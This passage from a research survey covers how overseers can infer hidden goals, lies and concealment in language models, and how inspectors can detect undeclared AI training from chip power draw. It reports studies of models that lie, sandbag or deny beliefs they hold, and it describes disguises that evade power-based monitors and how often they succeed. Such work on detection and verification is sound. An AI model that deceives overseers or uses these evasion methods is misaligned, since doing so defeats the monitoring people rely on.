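| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models predict the same results in the familiar setting, where the AI prefers treatment 1. They differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, which nobody has observed with high blood pressure. With blood pressure fixed high, an AI with model A expects success rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with model B expects 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 0. The observer could not determine which model the AI has by collecting more data from the familiar setting.

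Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a change of this kind. In the simplest version, the AI has no further information about the patient. The observer assumes the action would succeed in every unobserved case and an alternative would fail in all of them. If the alternative still has the higher success rate, the AI will not choose the action. If no alternative passes this test, the action is the best choice under at least one internal model that fits all the data.

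In the example, treatment 1 is known to work at high blood pressure for types 1 and 4, so its success rate is at least 0.4 and could be as high as 1. Treatment 0 is known to work only for type 4, but it might also work for the three types that nobody has observed at high blood pressure, so its success rate could be as high as 0.8. The observer therefore cannot rule out either treatment.

An observer can rule out one of two treatments only if the other's observed advantage is larger than the share of cases that nobody has observed. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients already had high blood pressure, and that treatment 1 worked for 70 of them and treatment 0 for 30. Even if treatment 0 also worked for the other 10 patients, it would work for only 40 in the new setting, fewer than the 70 for treatment 1, so the observer could rule it out.

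Data from several settings can narrow the range of possible internal models. But if the AI learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any action. Some beliefs remain hidden even in the familiar setting. Bellot and colleagues showed that behavior alone can never establish whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have had the same outcome if they had belonged to a different group.

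These results assume that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to achieve, which isn't possible if the AI withholds its goal. Bellot and colleagues therefore also considered an AI whose real goal is related but not identical to the outcome the observer measures. In the original example, the AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If at least 90% of the measured successes also satisfy the AI's real goal, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the relationship is unknown, the range is from −1 to 1, so the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choice from its behavior.

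### When mistakes look like goals

Real agents also make mistakes, and an observer may read these as signs of a goal. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, find its way across text maps of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole map and chose one step at a time. It made more mistakes on harder maps. The share of its steps that followed a shortest path fell from 97.3% on the smallest maps to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open maps to 66.6% in mazes. An observer who saw only its worst runs in the mazes might doubt that it was trying to reach the goal.

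The researchers also placed a key on some maps where it had no use. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were toward it. On maps with two equally short paths, one with a key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Someone applying inverse reinforcement learning to these runs would probably conclude that the model values keys. In a sense it does, but this does not mean that it is hiding a plan to collect them. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys lead to progress.

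To find out whether the model's wrong steps made sense from its own point of view, the researchers trained a small network to read the model's internal states and predict what was on each square of the map. The reconstructed maps were right for roughly 70% to 75% of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's steps were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the steps that were wrong on the real map, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes could therefore come from pursuing the right goal with a wrong picture of its surroundings.

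This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Because there are only four possible moves, some mistakes will look right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's steps also fit the real map slightly better than the reconstructed one, with about 87% of them optimal.

### When an agent does not act on what it knows

An agent can also have the right information and fail to use it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the same model on a single 9-by-9 map, where it had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. They analyzed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. From the model's internal states, they estimated its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each situation.

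Together, these estimates give the belief-action gap, which is the value the model loses by not choosing the best action according to its own beliefs:

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action.

If moving up is worth 2 and moving left is worth 1.5, a model that moves left has a gap of 0.5. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model act without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These averages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers estimated the model's values separately for each condition. The improvement did not appear to come from a more precise picture of the map, since the method located the model's position exactly from its internal states in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% afterward.

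The estimated values were also poor at predicting the model's actions. In new situations, they predicted 29.2% of its moves when it did not reason and 45.2% when it did. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. In a related experiment, the same method predicted 96.0% of moves when it learned from shortest paths, but 45.4% when it learned from the model's own choices. The method can therefore work well on consistent behavior, and the model's choices were probably too irregular for it. An overseer who applied inverse reinforcement learning to this model would have had trouble predicting its next move, let alone showing that it had a hidden goal.

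The model's preferences were also easy to change. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning and added a sentence stating that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given less than a 70% probability to the move it would eventually make. It still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. A single action may depend on a recent sentence in the model's reasoning as much as on any lasting goal.

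In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often this happens, and the separate question may have brought out information that the model did not use when it acted. The researchers found a similar pattern in a larger set of decisions they examined. The model's preferred move changed from a good one to a bad one 161 times while it reasoned, and in 66 of these cases it still answered all six questions about its situation correctly.

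An overseer cannot conclude from a bad action that the agent did not know enough to avoid it. Sandbagging is also harder to identify, because an agent that fails at something it knows how to do may not be failing on purpose.

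## Looking for signs of concealment in answers to unrelated questions

An overseer can also ask an agent questions unrelated to the suspected secret, because hiding one thing may slightly change how the agent answers questions about other things. If it does, anyone who can question the agent could look for the change without seeing its reasoning or knowing the truth about the secret.

### Yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie

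Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built an early detector of this kind. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave the right answer when asked normally. The detector works as follows:

1. After a suspected lie, ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Go back to the point just after the suspected lie before each one, so that the answers do not influence one another.
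2. Write the answers as a list of ones and zeros, *x*₁ to *x*₄₈.
3. Multiply each answer by a weight, add up the results and convert the total into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₄₈*x*₄₈.

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method that learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labeled examples. Of the 48 questions, 24 are about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and 14, such as whether blob fish can dance ballet under fried cucumbers, have no clear answer.

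In a version that used only the questions about lying, a question about whether it feels bad to say untrue things had the greatest weight, 2.41. At that weight, answering "no" instead of "yes" multiplies the odds of a lie by about 11. Two questions about being afraid or worried about getting caught had almost no weight. Asking GPT-3.5 outright whether it had just lied was useless, because it never admitted to lying.

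Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector on GPT-3.5 alone, using truthful answers and lies that it gave on instruction. They then applied it to other situations and models, mostly without retraining.

| Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, subjects left out of training | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one subject only | 0.98 |
| GPT-3.5, role-play with a reason to lie but no instruction | 0.76 |
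| GPT-3, four versions trained to lie | 0.94–1.00 |
| LLaMA-30B, four versions trained to lie | 0.75–1.00 |
| LLaMA-7B, five versions trained to lie | 0.46–1.00 |
| Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B, told to lie | 0.88 and 0.80 |

The role-play is closest to what an overseer would worry about. In one scene, the model plays a pet-shop salesperson who has to sell a breed of dog with health problems, and a buyer asks about the dog's health. The detector also struggled when cues in the prompt, such as a user's own wrong guess, led the model to a wrong answer. Its AUC was 0.42 for one kind of cue and 0.69 for another. These rose to 0.74 and 0.77 when the detector used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" instead of its answers, since the probabilities can shift without changing the answer.

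A high AUC does not provide a cutoff for deciding which answers to flag. Some experiments needed a different cutoff from the others, and an overseer would need labeled examples to find the right one.

### What the questions pick up

A model that has lied once may keep lying, including in its answers to the follow-up questions. Consistent with this, the detector treats wrong answers to the factual questions as signs of a lie. Across many different prompts, its score also correlated with the model's tendency to lie in later answers, at 0.84 to 0.96.

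The detector seems to measure a readiness to lie. It could flag a model that had been told to lie but had not yet said anything, and miss one that had lied and then been told to be truthful. When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answers with false ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tried to make GPT-3.5 lie once and then tell the truth. Only two of their 16 prompts worked. For those two, the detector's average probability of a lie was 0 with the factual questions, 0.33 with the ambiguous ones and 0.55 with those about lying. For honest prompts, it was 0 with every group of questions. So some signal can remain after the lying stops, but two prompts are weak evidence.

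The model that lied about one subject also gave more wrong answers on others. It answered 72% of questions on that subject incorrectly and 27% of questions on other subjects, compared with about 9% under honest prompts. Much of the detector's success may depend on these wrong answers on other subjects, in which case a model that lies more selectively would be harder to catch.

### Stories from a model with a hidden subject

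An auditor looking for hidden knowledge often does not know which subject to ask about, and so may never prompt a lie to investigate. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether a model that hides a subject writes differently even when nobody mentions that subject. They asked models for short stories and trained a small language model to classify each story as written by an honest model or a concealing one.

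The concealing models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 12B. Each withheld information about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy unless the user gave a password. The researchers avoided dangerous subjects because safety training may already affect how models respond to them.

Some models received further training on questions about the hidden subject, which taught them to answer only when the user gave the password. The training data also included ordinary requests, so that these models would otherwise behave as before. Other models received no further training, only an instruction in their prompt to keep the subject secret unless the user gave the password.

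In the easier of two test settings, the classifier learned from stories the audited model wrote with and without the secret. A real auditor would not have such examples. In the realistic setting, it learned only from stories by the other models, which were hiding other subjects. Half of the test stories came from honest models, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The classifier detected trained concealment with over 95% accuracy, even in the realistic setting. Its accuracy on prompted concealment was at most 73% in the easier setting, and it mostly failed in the realistic one.

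An auditor can improve on an accuracy of 73% per story by asking for many stories. If the classifier labelled 73% of each kind of story correctly and its errors were independent, a majority verdict over 21 stories would be right about 99% of the time. In most of the realistic tests, however, the classifier found no signal, so more stories would not help.

Ten computer science graduate students also tried to spot the concealing models. They studied labeled examples, then judged ten stories for each kind of concealment. They were right 64% of the time for prompted concealment and 70% for trained concealment, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also disagreed about which stories were suspicious. Their agreement was 3.4 for prompted concealment and 21.5 for trained concealment, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is complete agreement. The group did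 better than guessing, but one person's judgment of a single story was unreliable.

Prompted concealment was even harder to detect in larger models. Ashok and colleagues tested it in Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, using the easier setting. The classifier gave every story the same label, so it did no better than chance, and neither did a larger classifier. This failure could have a technical cause, but prompted concealment also became harder to detect as models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family, which suggests that the signal itself weakens. Trained concealment remained easy to detect at every size in that family.

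The researchers do not know why model size matters. Larger models may follow the instruction more precisely and apply it only when the hidden subject comes up. In that case, a story about something else would contain no sign of the concealment.

### Concealment or damage from training

The trained models may have been easy to detect because the training damaged their writing. Their stories were less fluent than those of the prompted models, with an average perplexity of 5.57 compared with 4.01. (Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.) They were also more repetitive, with an average of 228 different three-word sequences compared with 314.

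The experiment cannot separate the effects of concealment from damage caused by the extra training, because the honest stories came from the original models. A fairer comparison would use models that had received the same amount of training on the same subjects but had nothing to hide. Without that comparison, a detector might flag any narrowly trained model, including honest ones that developers train for narrow purposes.

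Ashok and colleagues argue that damage is not the whole explanation, because the classifier sometimes recognized prompted concealment, which does not noticeably worsen the writing. But any added instruction might change a model's stories a little, and the researchers did not compare the secret-keeping instruction with a harmless one of similar length.

The trained models also may not have been concealing anything in a meaningful sense. In *Did you lie?*, a study from AISI, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that models trained with a password may refuse by reflex, having learned to answer certain questions with "I don't know" without registering that they are hiding something. If so, their stories could hardly show signs of concealment, and the classifier must have detected side effects of the training.

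### Having lied and being ready to lie

The yes-or-no questions succeeded and the stories failed under different conditions, so the two results are compatible. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested models that had just lied. The lie was part of the conversation, often along with an instruction to lie, so it could influence every later answer. Ashok and colleagues tested models that would withhold an answer if asked for it, but nobody had asked. Nothing in the conversation was false, and the models could write the stories without using what they were hiding.

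Ashok and colleagues also put the 2023 questions to their own models. They trained a classifier on the answers of all models except the one being audited, then applied it to that model. The classifier flagged the original Llama 3 70B, which was hiding nothing. Asking more questions might not correct this kind of error, because an honest model may consistently give answers that would be suspicious coming from another model.

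### The questions on newer models

Cooney and colleagues tested a slightly different set of 50 yes-or-no questions on newer models. They measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and trained a separate classifier for each model. In the first test, models answered trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying, for example through role-play or pressure.

The questions worked fairly well here, with balanced accuracy ranging from 0.74 to 0.94 across models. Accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models, the opposite of what Ashok and colleagues found with stories. The models in this test had already lied when they were asked the questions, which may explain the difference. But the method could not be used on models such as GPT-OSS, whose reasoning cannot be turned off.

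The second test used 13 model organisms that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a behavior or a belief. One believed its user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it used the feminine forms of the verb and adjective. When asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender, although it stated in its private reasoning that it knew. The researchers used this reasoning to check that the models held the beliefs they denied.

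| Test of the yes-or-no questions | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Models prompted to lie about trivia | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Models trained to hide a behavior or belief | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| One model instructed to hide the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |

The last row helps to explain the drop. The model in that row was given the gender secret as an instruction, not through training, and the questions still failed to detect concealment. The type of secret seems to matter more than how the model acquired it. Instructing a model to lie about trivia may make it likely to lie about anything, but hiding a single fact should not affect its answer to a question about Venezuela.

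A language-model judge that read the conversation and the private reasoning did much better on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues caution that this comparison favors the judge, because they had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

The questions also did badly in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a public contest to build the best lie detector. According to EleutherAI (2026), which took part, the contest covered three model families with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions trained to lie in different styles. On the two validation sets used to rank teams during the contest, the organizers' version of the yes-or-no questions had an average AUC of 0.57 and a balanced accuracy of 0.51.

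### Checking the answer instead

The best black-box detectors in the contest mostly checked facts. Even a simple one, in which a smaller language model read the conversation and judged whether the other model had lied, averaged an AUC of 0.76. Its AUC was nearly perfect on one validation set (0.95 to 0.97) but close to guessing on the other (0.53 to 0.61).

EleutherAI improved on this by dividing the work into steps. Its judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply, then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims, and finally decides whether any of them is false or misleading. It decides twice, with the options "honest" and "deceptive" in a different order each time, to cancel any preference for either position. The average AUC rose to 0.93, and adding information from the suspect model's internal states raised it only to 0.95. That comparison is uncertain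 because *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that the official white-box tests may have run some Qwen models without the add-ons that changed their behavior.

A judge of this kind can sometimes detect hidden knowledge even when the reply contains no clue. EleutherAI collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly in five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong. It paired every question with the same reply, saying that the model did not know the answer. Three judges distinguished false denials from true ones with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking only whether the judge itself could answer the question gave a higher AUC, about 0.82.

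This works because models learn from similar text and tend to know the same things. When one of the two models did not know an answer, the other also did not know it about 96% of the time. The judge estimates what such a model probably knows, so it has little evidence when the secret is private, such as what an agent did yesterday or what it is trying to achieve. EleutherAI also questions how well a weaker judge can assess a model that knows more.

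Detectors trained on examples of lies also have difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to recognize their own lies in settings that included false statements under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistake and sandbagging. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on other lies gave almost no ability to detect sandbagging. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each setting, since they transferred best between settings that looked alike. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without any such training when simply asked about the lies.

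All these scores depend on knowing which answers are lies, which is hard to establish. About a quarter of the labels changed when Hopkins and colleagues had another model review them. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that the shortage of clear examples of honest and deceptive behavior is the main obstacle to progress on deception detectors.

The tests also provide little evidence about omission, because the contest counted an answer as a lie only if the model stated something it believed to be false. EleutherAI warns that deception in long agent tasks may instead take the form of omissions or slanted reports. An agent that copied the answer to a task and left that out of an otherwise accurate report would count as honest under the contest's definition.

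## Inferring undeclared computation from power use

A chip draws power whether or not anyone reports what it is doing, so a power meter can reveal undeclared work. In the studies of power use, the company or government that operates the hardware withholds information, rather than an AI agent. An inspector tries to infer from the power readings what kind of work the chips did, or how much. The readings do not show what a model knows or wants. An agent that used chips without permission would presumably leave similar traces, but these studies did not test that.

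Most of this research is meant to support agreements on AI development, which might require operators to register large training runs or stay below a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check compliance. The operator declares how it uses its chips. The inspector then has to establish that the declared work happened as described and that the chips did no other substantial work. Power readings are mainly useful for detecting undeclared work.

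### The operator's counters and the inspector's meter

AI chips have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Reading them takes almost no resources, but the operator controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could invent readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chip does something else. A better classifier would not solve this, because the false readings could look exactly like those from permitted work.

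An inspector can measure power independently by clamping a current probe around a power cable, so the readings never pass through the operator's hardware or software. To change the readings, the operator has to change how the chip draws power, which usually means changing the work itself. This method requires physical access, protection against tampering and probably a continuous presence on site. A power meter also measures only one quantity, while the chip's counters measure several.

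The alternative is to make the counters trustworthy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists three requirements: a tamper-resistant path from the counters to the monitoring program, a cryptographic signature on every reading, and proof that nobody has altered the program. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes using timed puzzles to show whether a chip is busy, which requires neither trusted counters nor a meter. The error rates of this method are unknown.

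### What makes training recognizable

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some examples. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change to improve the result. In the optimizer update, the chip makes those changes. Using a finished model, which is called inference, takes only forward passes.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari estimate that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. An inspector can't apply this ratio directly without knowing how many tokens the chip processed, so the pattern of power draw over time is more useful.

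Gargiulo and Kulp recorded this pattern on a single Nvidia H200, a data-center chip. Their probe measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and twenty-five other workloads, such as sorting, multiplying matrices and sitting idle. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training.

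Their classifier first determined whether a recording showed AI work and, if so, whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models absent from its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The classifier used only the shape of the current's fluctuations, not the current's overall strength.

The optimizer update seems to distinguish training from inference. The chip mostly calculates during the other phases of training, but it probably spends most of the update moving numbers to and from memory, so the current dips briefly and its remaining fluctuations are slower. Inference has no update, so it lacks this dip. Because the informative fluctuations are fairly slow, the classifier was still right about 95% of the time with 1/256 as many measurements per second.

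These results come from one chip, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. The inference recordings covered models processing prompts but never generating replies, so the results do not establish how the classifier would label a chatbot in normal use.

### What a disguise costs

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. To test each disguise, they trained the detector on the ordinary recordings and the other three disguises. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. They then added a rule that detects the brief power dip of a single optimizer update, which raised detection under the fourth disguise to at least 98%. They designed this rule after finding the weakness, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the detector would handle an unanticipated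 disguise.

The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model, so an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long to process the same training data, or correspondingly more chips. A forum post from 2026, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, argues that such a slowdown may deter operators who care about money, but not those who have enough money and time.

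### Training detection from the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much an inspector could learn if the counters were trustworthy. They read nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and a 3.06% false alarm rate.

This accuracy doesn't show that counters work better than a current probe, because Rahman and Tajdari sorted runs into two classes, Gargiulo and Kulp sorted them into three, and the teams used different workloads and recording lengths. But the counter study tested many kinds of chip, which Gargiulo and Kulp did not. A classifier trained on eight chip models was over 99% accurate on the ninth when nobody disguised the work.

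The researchers also developed twenty families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. On average, it detected 92.2% of training disguised with a family it had not seen. Disguises spread over several chips were the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or more, partly because the chips have to exchange data. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% when the researchers designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier.

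Rahman and Tajdari call this last case a "disaster scenario." According to the forum post, however, knowledge of how the detector works would be normal, because two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting it. The range from 43% to 87% may therefore be the more realistic guide.

### Comparing the power draw with declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of training may fail on kinds of training or permitted work that the examples do not cover. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest instead recording the typical chip activity of each permitted workload. If later activity matches none of the recordings, inspectors could examine the code. At the time, it was unclear how much the activity of a single workload would vary.

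*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the idea in November 2026 with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Current probe | Nine counters on the chip | Current probe |
| Readings per second | About 10 million | 1 | About 200,000 |
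| Hardware | One H200 | Nine models of Nvidia chip | One H200 |
| Detector learns from | Training, inference and other work | Training, inference and other work | Permitted work only |
| Meaning of an alarm | Probably training | Probably training | Probably undeclared work |

Kimpson's detector scores how unusual each five-second window looks compared with the permitted work. It learned from no examples of training, yet flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with hidden training under five kinds of disguise. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look unusual. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. For 47 of these episodes, an alarm was already active when the training began.

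The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. For a chip generating text, the data are compatible with up to about six false alarms an hour, which would be a heavy workload for inspectors.

Kimpson also applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to the new recordings. One labeled all the permitted prompt reading as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of it, but missed all the hidden training in the run that most resembled permitted work. Although both teams used the same type of chip, an inspector could not have known in advance which error to expect.

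### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's method depends on two separate sets of recordings of permitted work. The detector learns from one set what permitted work looks like, and the inspector uses the other to choose the cutoff above which a window counts as unusual. If a permitted workload is missing from both sets, the error is obvious. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97% of idle time.

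Other errors produce no warning. In one test, the detector learned only from text generation, but the recordings used to choose the cutoff also included idle time. The detector scored idle time as very unusual, which raised the cutoff until most idle windows passed, and hidden training passed too. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. Training during the inspector's reference recordings can have the same effect, so the inspector has to control those recordings.

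An inspector can look for this problem by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows of known training. Kimpson warns that this check can miss smaller errors, because ordinary training looks less like permitted work than hidden training does. The known training should therefore resemble permitted work as closely as hidden training might.

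The recordings also need to cover several days. A reference made in about four minutes flagged 29% of the same kind of text generation on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the same run. The test covered only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and a commercial operator with many models would have to declare and record far more kinds of work.

An alarm from this method is evidence of undeclared work, but not necessarily of training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts an investigation but does not establish a violation.

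### From one chip to a whole facility

At a large data center, an inspector may be able to meter only the supply to a rack or a building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a slower pattern that should still be visible at that level. When many chips train one model together, they calculate at the same time and then exchange their results. Power use typically drops by about 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Its pace drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip.

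The researchers' detector divides the power record into short overlapping pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then searches for the strongest frequency path through the whole record, penalizing sudden jumps in frequency. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm gives a high score, and random fluctuations do not. In simulations of undisguised training, the detector flagged at least 96% of five-minute windows at a false alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two meter readings a second.

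A day contains 288 such windows, so a facility with nothing to hide would still produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combine the evidence from successive windows:

1. For each window, find *p*, the share of simulated windows without the large training run that score at least as high.
2. Convert it to a weight, *e* = 1 / (2√*p*).
3. Multiply the weights of all windows so far, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000.

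An ordinary window with *p* = 0.5 has a weight of about 0.7 and reduces the product. A suspicious one with *p* = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five in a row would be enough for an alarm. When there is nothing to detect, the weight averages about 1. If the windows are also independent, the chance that the product ever exceeds 1,000 is at most about one in 1,000, however long the inspector watches. In 2,000 simulated days without the training run, the test raised three false alarms.

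The most effective disguise the researchers found hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but after a full day the test had flagged 87% of these runs. In one experiment, training a small language model to the same performance took 93% more computation with this disguise.

The researchers simulated all the power data and had not checked their model of inference against real measurements. Because the detector responds to the rhythm of power use rather than to training itself, other repetitive work could also cause an alarm, including some kinds of permitted inference.

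### Why power does not reveal the amount of computation

An agreement might limit how much computation an operator uses, which is harder to check than whether training took place. The same three researchers take up this problem in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). They describe a chip's power use as

P = rF + P₀.

*P* is the power in watts, or joules per second. *F* is the number of arithmetic operations per second, and *r* is the energy per operation in joules. *P*₀ is the overhead, including the chip's idle power and the power used for cooling. All four can change from moment to moment.

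The meter shows only *P*, so even an inspector who knew the overhead exactly could work out only the product of *r* and *F*. Suppose a chip uses 100 joules beyond its overhead. It may have done 100 operations at 1 joule each, or 50 at 2 joules each. A more accurate meter would not help, because both cases give the same reading. The amount of computation is therefore not identifiable from power alone, just as the delivery robot's goal was not identifiable from its trips.

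This matters because operations don't all take the same known amount of energy. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. The number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number and how it encodes them, had the largest effect, changing the energy by a factor of 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a factor of almost two, because circuits use energy when their bits switch. The chip's voltage also matters, but the researchers could not vary it.

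### A bound on hidden work

An inspector can still calculate the largest amount of hidden work that the power readings don't rule out. Kimpson and colleagues use β for this amount as a share of declared capacity, which is the number of operations the chip could do in the same period using the declared number format. If β is 0.2, the chip could have done hidden work equal to a fifth of that capacity without it being detectable from the power readings.

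Energy sets one limit on hidden work. The inspector has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced, including honest work with an unusually high cost per operation. If the declared work actually used less energy than that, hidden work could account for the difference. Time sets another limit, because the chip can do hidden work only when the declared work leaves it free. The bound is the smaller of the two:

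β = min{ [*h*(*r*_high − *r*_low) + Δ*P*₀/*F*_max] / *r*_hidden , (1 − *h*)γ }.

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and *r*_high and *r*_low are the highest and lowest energy use per declared operation. Δ*P*₀ is the uncertainty about the overhead, *F*_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format, and *r*_hidden is the lowest energy use per hidden operation. Finally, γ is the chip's top speed for hidden operations divided by its top speed for declared ones.

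On the A100, the worst case occurs when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. Declared operations take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules and hidden ones at least 0.51. The uncertainty about the overhead adds 0.13 picojoules per operation of capacity:

energy limit: (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16

time limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The bound can exceed 1 because the chip can do operations in a simpler number format twice as fast as the declared ones, while β counts both kinds equally. A bound above 1 means that the power reading cannot rule out more hidden operations than the chip could have done in the declared format.

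The figure of 1.16 combines the worst value of every uncertain quantity, and a real chip may not be able to reach all of them at once. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of actual runs that used the same total energy, one with only declared work and one with hidden work as well. The hidden work reached 0.41 of declared capacity. The most an operator could hide on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, at least under the conditions tested.

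### What narrows the bound

Extra information helps by ruling out some explanations for a reading. Each row in the table includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| Condition | Bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
| The inspector has the power reading and can confirm the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The inspector also reruns the declared work to measure its energy cost, and knows the original chip's clock speed and how it used its memory | 0.34 |
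| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in a tested part of a language model | 0.071 |
| The overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

In theory, rerunning the work greatly improves the bound, but the inspector needs to know the chip's clock speed. A chip's voltage changes with its clock speed, so the same operation can use different amounts of energy in the original run and the inspector's rerun. Inspectors cannot reliably read the clock speed of a chip they do not control, and without it, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, but they have not tested this.

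The last two rows depend on assumptions about what the operator is doing. The hidden operations that used the least energy in the experiments produced nothing useful, so the researchers replaced their figure of 0.51 picojoules with 2.53, which they measured for part of a working language model. This change accounts for the whole drop from 0.34 to 0.071, but some other useful computation might use less energy. A more modest assumption is that the hidden work uses the same number format as the declared work, which is plausible if the operator is training an advanced model. This assumption alone lowers the bound from 1.16 to 0.66.

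The bound could be weaker outside the laboratory. The researchers measured only A100 chips and could not set the chips' clock speed, so an operator who can set it may have more room to hide work. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, which was acceptable in their laboratory but would not be in an inspection. An outside meter would add its own errors and would also count the energy used for cooling and lost in the power supply.

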